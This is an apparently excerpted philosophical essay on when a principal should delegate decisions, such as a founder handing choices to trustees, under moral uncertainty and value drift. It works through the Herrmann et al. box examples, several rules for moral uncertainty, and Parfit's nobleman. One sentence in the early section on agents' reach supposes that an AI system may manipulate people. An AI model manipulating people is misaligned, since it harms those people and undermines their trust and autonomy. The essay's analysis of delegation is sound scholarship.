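Herrmann and colleagues also compare delegating with deciding alone when values differ. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. The principal, Alice, can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. The contents are worth 2 on average, so if she decides alone, she will always open it.

An agent, Bob, learns one of the two payoffs that the box does not contain. If he shares Alice's values, he opens the box when he has ruled out −5, because 3 or 8 remains, and when he has ruled out 3, because −5 and 8 average 1.5. He leaves it shut when he has ruled out 8, because −5 and 3 average −1. Alice then gets 2.33 on average. But suppose opening the box is worth either 4 more to Bob than it pays or 3 less, while both he and Alice value a shut box at 0. If Alice thinks these two shifts are equally likely, delegation is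 worth 1.92 to her. She should decide for herself, because opening the box without Bob's help is worth 2.

| Who decides | When they open the box | Average payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Always | 2.00 |
| Bob, with her values | Unless he has ruled out 8 | 2.33 |
| Bob, with 4 added | Always | 2.00 |
| Bob, with 3 subtracted | Only if he has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |
| Bob, either shift equally likely | | 1.92 |

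If 4 is added, Bob is so eager to open the box that he ignores what he has learned, and Alice gets what she would have got by deciding alone. The whole loss comes from the possibility that he is too reluctant to open it. Any shift between −1.5 and +1 would not change his choices. If Alice feared only the subtraction of 3, she should delegate as long as there was at least a one in three chance that Bob shared her values.

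Delegating can also be worthwhile when the agent has a different attitude to risk. In another case from Herrmann and colleagues, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob again learns one value that the box does not hold, but he values a gain or loss by the square root of its size. His decisions earn Alice about $23 on average, compared with $29 if he shared her attitude. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and conclude that she should still delegate. On these payoffs she should not, because the fee would average $25 even if she paid it only when he opened the box.

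The options an agent has access to can matter more than its accuracy or values. In a third case, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can open three boxes and he can open five. Her boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 to her, the last because she would leave it shut. If she is equally likely to face each, she averages 0.67. Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice would still gain by delegating if Bob's fee or mistakes reduced that average by up to 1.23. Even an agent who wanted to harm her would be worth using if his worst option was better for her than her own best.

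Greater reach can also make delegation worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system may have sophisticated ways of manipulating people, or may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that no human would have faced. Similarly, a founder's trustees gain reach as her endowment grows.

A principal who will face many similar decisions could test an agent by delegating some of them and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this for cases where mistakes do little harm. It works for Alice because she can see what each box yielded. A founder who lets her trustees make a few small grants can see how many hens the grants freed from cages, but not whether that was worth more than relieving poverty.

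### Treating moral theories as states of the world

These theorems can also apply when the possible states of the world differ in which moral theory is true rather than in their physical facts. In the endowment example, Project X is worth 10 only if theory A is true, and Project Y is worth 10 only if theory B is true. Trustees who accept these figures but have credence 0.8 in B disagree with the founder about how likely each state is. Their difference in values can then be treated as a difference in beliefs, so total trust is the condition for delegating to them.

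Suppose again that the trustees will favour the correct theory 85 per cent of the time and have credence 0.75 in the theory they favour. As before, learning that they favoured B would raise the founder's credence in B to 0.79. Learning that they favoured A would raise her credence in A to 0.89. Both figures are above 0.75, so she can let the trustees make any decision that depends only on which of the two theories is true.

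Now suppose that the trustees are just as reliable but always end up 95 per cent certain. The founder no longer totally trusts them, and there are some decisions she should keep. If a Project Z is worth 9 on either theory, the trustees would turn it down because they would expect 9.5 from the project they favoured. On average their choice would be worth only 8.5, so she should fund Z herself. If the only options are X and Y, however, their overconfidence does no harm, and she should still prefer their 8.5 to the 6 she can get alone.

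The founder can treat a difference in values this way only if she regards the trustees' moral views as evidence. A realist can do so, and so can a subjectivist if the trustees are enough like her. Anyone who wants a yacht can be described as having a high credence in the theory that yachts are what matters. Describing her trustees like that would not lead the founder to totally trust them, because learning that they held the theory would not raise her own credence in it.

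She and the trustees also have to agree on what each option would be worth if a given theory were true. A trustee might share her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 but think that Project Y is worth 20 if theory B is true. He would expect 8 from Y and 6 from X, so he would choose Y. If there is a fact about how much is at stake under theory B, she can treat each possible amount as a further state of the world and ask whether his view is evidence about which amount is correct. Otherwise, their disagreement about what Y is worth is a difference in preferences.

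Some moral theories give different people different aims. If the correct theory requires everyone to put their own family first, a founder and a trustee could agree completely about ethics and still each want the money to go to their own children. A trustee may also hold the right moral beliefs but not act on them. In both cases, the trustee ranks the options differently from the founder without having any mistaken beliefs, so the theorem for shared values doesn't apply.

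A harder problem is that the trustees may come to accept a theory nobody has thought of yet. The founder can assign some credence to unknown theories, but she can't say what X or Y would be worth if one of them were true. So she can't check in advance whether she would agree with her trustees after such a discovery, even though it might be the kind she would learn the most from.

When these conditions don't hold, the founder can use the theorem of Herrmann and colleagues. She then has to ask whether she would prefer what her trustees prefer if she knew everything they believed and wanted. She asks much the same question when she and her trustees differ only in their beliefs. Whether she calls the disagreement factual or moral matters less than whether learning about it would change her mind.

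### Whether moral judgement should be left to others

A founder might pass all these tests and still feel uneasy about letting someone else make a moral decision for her. Philosophers discuss a similar unease about moral deference, which is believing or acting on a moral claim because someone else has vouched for it. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) quotes Howell's example of Google Morals, an imaginary app that answers any ethical question. Many people think there would be something wrong with using it to decide whether to eat a steak, even if it was reliable, but few would object to asking an app about physics.

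Optimists about moral deference think the unease is mostly mistaken. David Enoch, the best known of them, argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this compelling. If someone else is better placed to judge, refusing to defer can be reckless. Pessimists think deference has its own drawbacks. Alison Hills, for example, argues that people who defer do not understand why their beliefs are true, and that such understanding matters for virtue and for the moral worth of their actions.

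Knutzen defends a moderate pessimism. If a woman learns from a friend that there are arctic foxes in Kamchatka, she can still believe it on the friend's word twenty years later. But if she learns from the same friend that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong, and twenty years later can give no other reason for thinking so, something has gone wrong, even though there may have been nothing wrong with taking the friend's word at first. He does not think understanding explains the difference. People differ in how likely they are to reach understanding, so on Hills's account those with less education would have weaker reasons to think for themselves, which he finds hard to accept.

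He appeals instead to what people need to take part in morality together. They owe each other reasons for what they do, and "Sam told me" is a poor reason to offer. They also need to correct the moral norms they inherit, which works better when many people think independently, because mistakes then spread less easily. Covaci locates the harm in repeated deference, because someone who keeps deferring stops exercising her capacity for practical deliberation and so fails to develop it.

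Most of these objections apply only weakly to a founder who delegates a single decision. She does not have to believe anything on her trustees' authority, and can keep her credence of 0.6 in theory A while they deliberate. The trustees may fully understand the reasons for their choice. If a poor family asks why the money went to hens, the founder can say only that her trustees chose this, but the trustees can explain why. She can require them in the deed to give their reasons, and she would have less reason to delegate to an agent that gave reliable verdicts without explaining them.

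Knutzen and Covaci both treat the fault in deference as a reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. The theorems leave this fault out because they assume that an option is worth the same whoever chooses it, but a founder can subtract it from the value of delegating. In the endowment case, delegating to trustees who were certain to keep the founder's concerns gained 2.5, a quarter of the value of funding the right project. The fault would change her decision only if she valued making the choice herself at more than that.

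The objection is much stronger against a society that routinely leaves its moral decisions to one adviser, such as the Google Morals app. Each person might be right to trust the app over her own judgment, but if everyone relied on it, a mistake in its moral advice would affect them all at once. After a generation, few people might have enough practice in moral reasoning to notice the mistake.

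## How rival moral theories judge the choice to delegate

The founder was using a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness, when she compared the 8.5 she could expect from her trustees with the 6 she could get alone. Philosophers have proposed several other rules, and on the same figures some favour delegating while others favour deciding today.

Delegation is one more option that each moral theory can assess, alongside the two projects. On the earlier figures, where d is the chance that the trustees abandon her concerns (an outcome worth −10), it is worth 8.5 − 18.5d whichever theory is true:

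| Option | Value if theory A is true | Value if theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fund X now | 10 | 0 |
| Fund Y now | 0 | 10 |
| Delegate, d = 0.05 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Delegate, d = 0.15 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

These figures and the calculations based on them are illustrations, not estimates. Neither theory ranks delegation first, which is a problem for rules that always select some theory's top-ranked option, because they can never select delegation.

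### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule for acting under moral uncertainty is My Favourite Theory, which says that a person should choose an option that is permissible according to the theory she finds most credible. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996. It is easy to apply, and it doesn't require her to compare how much is at stake on different theories.

Her favourite theory is A, on which X is worth 10. Delegation is worth at most 8.5 on A, because even trustees who were sure to keep her concerns would have a 15 per cent chance of wrongly choosing Y. Infallible trustees would do no better than she can by choosing X today. Resolving her moral uncertainty can therefore never make delegation the better choice under this rule. She even has a reason to avoid moral inquiry, which might lead her or her trustees away from theory A.

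She could still have a factual reason to wait. If the endowment doubled and each dollar did as much good as before, delegation would be worth 17 − 37d on theory A, which is more than 10 if d is below about 0.19. But on theory A, she would do even better by investing the money and requiring the trustees to fund X.

The rule's verdict also depends on how she counts theories. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival view, who then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms and gives each 0.3. The rival is now this person's favourite theory, although they have learned nothing that bears on their decision. The founder could likewise divide theory A into one version that counts only health and another that also counts income. Both versions favour X, but theory B would now have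 the highest credence, at 0.4, and she would have to fund Y.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, offer a less arbitrary way to count theories. According to MacAskill and Ord, they treat two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. But hardly anyone could be certain of that about two theories that differ at all. A real person would therefore spread her credence over a huge number of theories, and her favourite might have a tiny share. In one of MacAskill and Ord's examples, a woman has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of a view that gives priority to the worse off. My Favourite Theory tells her to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions agree that this is wrong.

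She could avoid the problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, a rule known as My Favourite Option, because the result doesn't depend on how she divides up the theories. But if only the best option on each theory is permissible, X has a 60 per cent chance of being permissible, Y has a 40 per cent chance and delegation has none, so she would never delegate under this rule either.

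MacAskill and Ord give a case in which ruling out an option because it is wrong on every view under consideration seems reckless. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the whole vial to the woman would leave her with a welfare of 50, while giving it to the chimpanzee would cure it completely, for a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, both will survive with a welfare of 49. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it does not count at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but each of the other options is extremely wrong on one of them, so it seems clear that she should split it.

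Delegation is like splitting the drug in that the founder knows it is second best, but it can lower the risk of getting nothing of value. That risk is 40 per cent if she funds X and 15 per cent if she delegates to trustees who are sure to keep her concerns. The comparison is not exact, since splitting the drug carries no such risk, and it gets weaker as d rises.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

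Maximising expected choiceworthiness does allow her to choose a second-best option, and as before it favours delegating while d is below about 0.135.

The main argument for this rule is that people should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike. Some object that moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to assign probabilities to moral claims. MacAskill and Ord reply that the thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

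Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, thinks the analogy fails. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, which is one reason to maximise expected value. Moral errors do not even out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of the same type. Lloyd also notes that moral theories disagree about how much risk to take, so a rule that is neutral about risk already favours some theories over others. In the endowment example, a founder who keeps funding X will be wrong every year if theory B is true, and a cautious theory would give the possibility of a −10 more weight than its probability suggests.

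A more practical difficulty is that the sum needs a common scale. The figures above assume that a unit of value on theory B is worth the same as a unit on theory A. If it is worth k units instead, the expected value of X is 6, that of Y is 4k, and that of delegation is (0.6 + 0.4k) × (8.5 − 18.5d). The verdict then depends on k:

| Value of one unit on theory B, in units of theory A | Delegate while d is below | Otherwise fund |
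|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | X |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | X |
| 1 | 0.135 | X |
| 1.5 | 0.189 | X or Y |
| 2 | 0.151 | Y |
| 5 | 0.044 | Y |
| 10 | never | Y |

Delegation works best when the stakes under the two theories are about equal after the decision-maker weights them by her credence in each. If the weighted stakes are far higher under one theory, she should act on that theory herself, because even a small chance that the trustees will decide against it is too great a risk.

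MacAskill and Ord argue that some comparisons between theories are easy. If two forms of utilitarianism differ only in that one ignores Richard Nixon's welfare, they agree about the value of everyone else's. By the same reasoning, if theory B differed from theory A only in counting animals as well as people, the two would agree about the value of helping people. The founder's theory B doesn't fit this description, since it gives Project X no value. Lloyd rejects even comparisons between theories that differ only in whose welfare counts. A theory on which only humans matter might be said to give them more value than a theory on which other beings matter too.

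He also gives a case where no fixed scale seems to work. Total utilitarians care about the sum of happiness and average utilitarians about the average. Suppose one unit of total happiness matters as much on the first view as one unit of average happiness does on the second. Increasing the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness would then matter 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. Changing the scale to avoid this result produces the opposite imbalance in other cases. MacAskill and Ord accept that the two views may not be comparable, and they defend their rule only for cases where comparison is possible. To rely on the rule, the founder would have to know that hers is such a case.

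*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) points out that many moral views don't include quantities. The Ten Commandments, for example, don't assign a numerical value to keeping the Sabbath. Makins proposes asking how strongly a person would desire each option if she supposed that a given theory were true. All the values then come from one person, so they share a scale. This would give the founder her missing number. But if she would care little about hens even supposing theory B were true, her indifference would count against helping them.

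### Theories with enormous stakes

In the table, theory B overrules theory A when B's stakes are ten times higher. A theory with much less credence can do the same if its stakes are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The robot has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and credence 0.01 in a duty-based theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it has nearly all its credence in favors the left.

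A theory that the founder thinks very unlikely could stop her from delegating in the same way. Suppose she has credence 0.01 in theory C, on which handing a moral decision to others is a grave wrong worth −1,000, while X and Y are each worth 0. Theory C then lowers the expected value of delegation by 10 (0.01 × 1,000), and even infallible and perfectly loyal trustees could not make up for that loss.

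The founder cannot solve the problem by giving such theories no credence. MacAskill and Ord object that she would then have to be certain that no evidence could change her mind, even if everyone else came to accept the theory after long reflection. Their main reply is that extreme stakes cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, as when someone gives a small credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem in that case should also solve it for moral uncertainty. This defends the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty but leaves the founder without advice.

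They also suggest that high stakes may depend partly on the choice of scale. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and he has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which no number of lives can justify lying. If he assumes that absolutists and utilitarians agree about the value of a life, lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist view. But he could assume that they agree about how bad lying is, and that absolutists think a life matters infinitely less than a lie. On this second scale, the utilitarian case for lying is 99 times as strong as the absolutist case against it. So if Doug gives the second scale even a ninety-ninth as much credence as he gives absolutism, he should lie. The founder might treat theory C in the same way, but her decision would then depend on how she divided her credence between scales, and it is hard to see what evidence could guide her.

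Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is, by their definition, as fanatical as a rule can be, and propose replacing the average with something less sensitive to extreme scores. One of their alternatives, which they prove is not fanatical, picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. In the endowment case, the founder has more than half her credence in theory A, so each option's median score is the score theory A gives it. X gets 10 and delegation gets at most 8.5. The median rule therefore prevents theory C's scores from affecting her choice, but it also excludes theory B's.

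### A parliament of moral theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Under this approach, a person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and then do what the parliament would decide. The founder's parliament would have 60 delegates for theory A and 40 for theory B.

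If the delegates simply voted, theory A would win every time. Newberry and Ord therefore have them negotiate believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party can then affect what the others expect, so large parties have a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the founder never has to act on an option that hardly any delegate supports.

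An example about dinner shows how this can favour an option that few theories rank first. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in one that forbids pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine has the highest chance of being permissible, at 50 per cent. But no delegate in Kira's parliament would strongly object to the curry, and Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on it.

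If the delegates in the founder's parliament reach no deal, they expect a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Y. This lottery is worth 6 to theory A's delegates and 4 to theory B's. If d is 0.10, delegation is worth 6.65 to both groups, so both should vote for it. If d is 0.15, delegation is worth about 5.7 to both, so only theory B's delegates would prefer it to the lottery.

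Under the proposed voting rule, though, the delegates can also make a partial deal. Suppose d is 0.15, and 20 of theory A's delegates vote for X while the other 40 join theory B's 40 in voting to delegate. The delegates believe this gives X a 20 per cent chance and delegation 80 per cent. Theory A's delegates then expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.725 = 6.58, and theory B's expect 4.58, so both groups do better than they would without a deal. When the founder counts the votes, delegation wins by 80 to 20. Such deals are possible until d reaches about 0.19, so her parliament would accept a higher risk of drift than maximising expected choiceworthiness allows.

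Theory A's delegates would not have made this bargain if they had known the real rule, because X would have won by 60 votes to 40 without it. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would notice the deception, but say we can stipulate that imaginary ones would not. That is fair for a thought experiment, but it means the bargain shows what theory A's delegates would accept if they had less power than they do.

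Some of the parliament's advantages remain despite this worry. It needs no common scale, and theory C would get one delegate in a hundred however high its stakes. Newberry and Ord also claim that it is better at finding compromises. If a Project Z were worth 4.8 on both theories, someone maximising expected choiceworthiness would never choose it, whatever her credences, because either X or Y would always be worth at least 5 in expectation. Some kinds of parliament might choose Z, but the founder's would not if its delegates valued a lottery at its average, because no deal involving Z could give one side more than 6 and the other more than 4.

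A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks X above Y and Y above delegation, the second ranks Y above delegation and delegation above X, and the third ranks delegation above X and X above Y. Two-thirds would choose X over Y, two-thirds Y over delegation, and two-thirds delegation over X. If the founder put the options to her parliament in pairs, whether she delegated would depend on which pair came last.

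### Dividing the endowment among theories

So far the founder has treated the endowment as a sum that cannot be split. Lloyd suggests that she imagine each theory as an agent who owns a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it. The agents may spend their shares or make contracts with each other. In his example, a donor with credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations gives 60 per cent of her donations to the first cause and 40 per cent to the second. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness instead, she would usually give everything to one cause.

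*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) defends a similar view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think a proportional split is part of common sense, and note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, seem to follow it. It is uncertain how widely people share this intuition, and a founder who doesn't has less reason to accept the theory.

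On these accounts the founder would spend 60 per cent of the endowment on X and 40 per cent on Y unless both agents preferred something else. Each agent can decide separately whether to hand over its share to the trustees, and at first neither has any reason to. Theory A's agent gets 6 by spending its share on X. If it hands over that share, it gets at most 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1, because the trustees might choose Y.

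What each agent wants is for the other to hand over its share, since the trustees might spend that on the first agent's project. With d at 0.05, and assuming that value is proportional to money, the results are as follows:

| | Theory B's agent spends its 40% | Theory B's agent entrusts its 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory A's agent spends its 60%** | A gets 6.0, B gets 4.0 | A gets 9.0, B gets 3.0 |
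| **Theory A's agent entrusts its 60%** | A gets 4.5, B gets 8.5 | A gets 7.6, B gets 7.6 |

Each agent does better by keeping its share, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give up their shares than if both keep them. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a donor with the same problem. She is undecided between a theory that favours funding fertility treatment and one that favours funding contraception. If she splits her money, the effects cancel out, so spending it all on malaria nets would be better according to both theories. They propose a contract to solve the problem, and this also works for the endowment.

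Kaczmarek and colleagues find the terms using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. With d at 0.05, the agents would entrust the whole endowment. With d at 0.15, they would spend 18 per cent on X now and entrust the remaining 82 per cent. Theory A's agent would then expect 6.5 and theory B's 4.7. Lloyd uses a different solution that depends only on how each agent ranks the possible agreements, and it gives the same division at this level of risk. Once d passes about 0.19, no contract helps both sides, and the agents split the money 60 to 40.

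The four rules can now be compared at several levels of risk:

| Rule | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.15 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Delegate | Delegate | Fund X | Fund X |
| My Favourite Theory | Fund X | Fund X | Fund X | Fund X |
| Parliament, with partial deals | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate | Fund X |
| Bargaining over shares | Delegate all | Delegate 90%, 10% to X | Delegate 82%, 18% to X | 60% to X, 40% to Y |

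Lloyd stipulates that each agent is certain its own theory is true. Each will therefore pay to consult an infallible oracle about ethics, because it expects the oracle to agree with it. Similarly, theory A's agent agrees to delegate because it expects the trustees to choose X, while theory B's agent agrees because it expects them to choose Y. They cannot both be right, but the contract is still a good one for the founder because she thinks the trustees will probably favour whichever theory is true.

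Bargaining resists fanaticism and needs no common scale. If theory B's values were all ten times larger, the product of the two gains would be ten times larger for every possible agreement, so the best agreement would be the same. However, the founder cannot give a theory more influence by deciding that more is at stake on it. If she became convinced that neglecting hens was a hundred times worse than she had thought, theory B's agent would still own 40 per cent. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks comparisons of stakes between theories are meaningless, but someone who thinks they are sometimes meaningful should see it as a serious drawback.

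Dividing resources also makes no sense for many choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, which nobody can do in proportion to her credences. A founder who wanted to give a single board full control of her foundation would also face a choice she couldn't divide. For such choices, Lloyd proposes a lottery in which each agent's chance of deciding matches the credence in its theory, though the agents may agree on an option before the draw.

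The result also depends on what happens if the theories fail to agree. Lloyd reports that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who examined an earlier bargaining theory, thought this was unclear and listed doing nothing as one possibility. If failure to agree left the endowment unused, and the agents could neither split it nor draw lots, delegation would be the only choice better for both agents than leaving it unused. They would accept it for any d below about 0.46.

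### When credences change

Over fifty years, the founder and her trustees will make many grants, and their credences will change. A rule that looks sensible for each grant may do badly over the whole series.

An example adapted from Lloyd shows this. A founder has 100 units of money to spend on D or E now, and will have another 100 to spend on E or F later. On theory A, each unit is worth 10 if it goes to D, 2 if it goes to E and 1 if it goes to F. On theory B, the figures are 1, 2 and 10. Suppose she finds theory B slightly more plausible now and will find theory A slightly more plausible later. If she follows the more plausible theory each time, she will fund E twice, which is worth 400 on both theories. Funding D and then F would have been worth 1,100 on both.

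MacAskill and Ord imagine a related case, in which a man is torn equally between a radical anti-abortion view and a view that permits abortion. If he may follow either theory at any time, he may sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. In their version of My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson and Torpman reply that when theories tie for first place, he should follow the one he has violated less recently. This rule makes his conduct more coherent, but it doesn't apply to the founder, because her theories never tie. One overtakes the other between her two decisions.

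A defender of My Favourite Theory could say that anyone who changes her mind may regret her earlier choices, whatever rule she follows. This is partly right. Someone maximising expected choiceworthiness could also fund E twice, but only if her credence in theory A was below one-ninth at the first choice and her credence in theory B was below one-ninth at the second. Under My Favourite Theory, a shift in credence from 49 to 51 per cent is enough to produce the same result.

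My Favourite Option can go wrong even when credences stay the same. In another case from MacAskill and Ord, Ursula has about a third of her credence in each of three theories. She swaps a first option for a second, the second for a third and the third for a fourth, each time because two of the three theories rank the new option higher. But all three theories rank the fourth option below the first.

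A parliament that deals with each grant separately has a similar weakness, since theory B's delegates cannot concede now in exchange for getting their way later. Newberry and Ord say the problem disappears if the parliament settles every decision at once, but then the decision becomes too complex for the parliament to offer practical guidance. Lloyd's agents can trade across time more easily, and in the case above they would agree to fund D first and F second.

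Such contracts could bind trustees whose moral views have changed. Suppose theory A's agent gives up something today in return for a promise that a fifth of all later grants will go to poverty, and fifty years later the trustees have almost no credence in theory A. Lloyd thinks theory A's claim on the grants should shrink, because "the dead hand" of past credences should not govern a later choice. On Lloyd's view, a person should do at each decision what would have been appropriate if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This lets the trustees act on what they have learned, but if their credences have merely drifted, it also frees them from an agreement that would have limited the damage.

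### Theories that care who decides

Under theories A and B, it does not matter who makes the decision, as long as the money goes to the right project. Under other theories it does matter, because some duties belong to a particular person and cannot be handed over. If the founder made her fortune from battery farms, she may owe amends for the harm, and trustees who funded better housing for hens fifty years from now would not be making amends in the way she could. If she has promised money to a village clinic, she breaks her promise by letting others decide whether to pay.

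In cases like these she can often pay what she owes first and delegate the rest, but this doesn't help if her duty is to make the decision herself. Suppose she has credence 0.1 in a milder version of theory C, on which delegating is worth −20 and either project is worth 0, and divides the remaining 0.9 between theories A and B in the same proportions as before. X is then worth 5.4 in expectation and delegation is worth 0.9 × (8.5 − 18.5d) − 2. She should delegate only if d is below about 0.015, compared with 0.135 before. Under My Favourite Theory, she would ignore theory C. On the bargaining accounts, theory C's agent would own a tenth of the endowment, but if theory C forbids delegating any of the money, withholding that tenth from the trustees would not be enough to comply with it.

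The value of self-government, by contrast, favors delegation. On some views, later people have a claim to make the decisions that shape their lives, even if they decide badly. A founder who settles everything today treats them only as recipients. If she had credence 0.1 in such a view instead of theory C, and it valued delegation at +20, the limit on d would rise to about 0.255. A change in what the trustees want would not count against delegation on such a view, because the right to decide includes the right to decide differently. People give a similar reason for leaving later generations free to amend a constitution.

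But a board that chooses its own members does not give anyone else self-government. Someone who valued self-government might want the founder to bypass her trustees and give the money, or a vote on how to spend it, to the poor communities that Project X would serve. Project Y would serve hens, which cannot vote or manage a fund, so somebody would still have to decide for them.

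## Deciding for a later self with different values

A person who leaves a decision to her future self may be leaving it to someone who wants something different. Derek Parfit gives the example of a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The young man is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document, and he tells her that he releases her from her promise.

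### Whether the older man can release her

Someone who receives a promise can normally cancel it, unless something clouds his judgement, as when a smoker who made his friends promise never to give him cigarettes begs them for one. But the older nobleman is of sound mind, so he can cancel the promise even though it covered this very request. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

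Parfit concludes that the wife can believe she is still committed only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else. His theory of personal identity allows this. He thinks that what matters in survival includes psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These links come in degrees and usually weaken over time. When they are weak enough, people may naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that the young man she married no longer exists, and that nobody can release her from her promise to him, just as nobody could release her from a promise to help the children of a friend who has since died.

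However, if the older man is like a different person, the young man is giving away an estate that somebody else will inherit. Parfit thinks people have moral duties to their future selves, who, like future generations, "have no vote". So the language of successive selves explains why the wife might feel loyal to the young man, but it doesn't show that his wishes should prevail.

In the 1984 version, but not the 1973 one, the young man calls the older one his "corrupted later self". By calling him "corrupted", he assumes that the change will be value drift. If the older man had instead learned, from years of running an estate, that the plan would leave the peasants hungry, his wife could release him out of loyalty to the young man, who wanted to help them.

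### Whose values count

Bricker holds in *Prudence* that a person's prudence depends on their own concept of the good, and that this concept keeps changing. One response is that only present values count. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends a version of this view, that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it serves a current desire. That desire can be about the distant future. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he will still want this later, so on this view he has a reason to sign.

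This view looks worse when the later self has to live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. A defender of present values can reply that Erik also wants his older self to be happy, and that this desire counts against paying. But some people have no such desire, such as Parfit's example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it in fifty years. Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit was partly right that subjectivists struggle with such cases, because future reasons sometimes have authority over present choices.

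A second response is to decide by the values the person will hold at the time of the outcome. This gives the right answer for Erik, but it is incomplete when the choice determines the later values. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and will prefer being married if he does not. Bykvist argues that he should compare the two lives only by how he would feel about each while leading it. Suppose that, once married, the man would rate married life at 4 and single life at 6, while if he stayed single he would rate single life at 2 and married life at 5. On Bykvist's view, he should compare the 4 with the 2, and marry.

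Bykvist asks about prudence, or what is good for the person himself. The older nobleman might well enjoy his life more as a landowner, which is a prudential reason for the young man not to sign. But the young man's ideals are about the peasants, and the older man's enjoyment is not evidence of what they should have.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's own answer is that all of a person's selves count. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. For beliefs about the facts, she should simply use her present credences. For values, she should take a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves, and choose the option with the highest expected result. If the weights α add up to 1, the value of an outcome is

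U = α(past) × U(past) + α(present) × U(present) + α(future) × U(future)

To apply this to the nobleman, suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 to the young man and 2 to the older one, while keeping it is worth 0 to the young man and 10 to the older one. Leave out selves before the young man, and let w be the weight on the older man. Giving the land away is then worth 10 − 8w and keeping it is worth 10w:

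| Weight on the older man | Give the land away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 8 |

The answer changes at a weight of about 0.56, so it depends mostly on the weights. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one through shared memories, similar values or sacrifices that one made for the other. Because sacrifices count, even past selves can have some weight, although many philosophers think that abandoned desires should have none.

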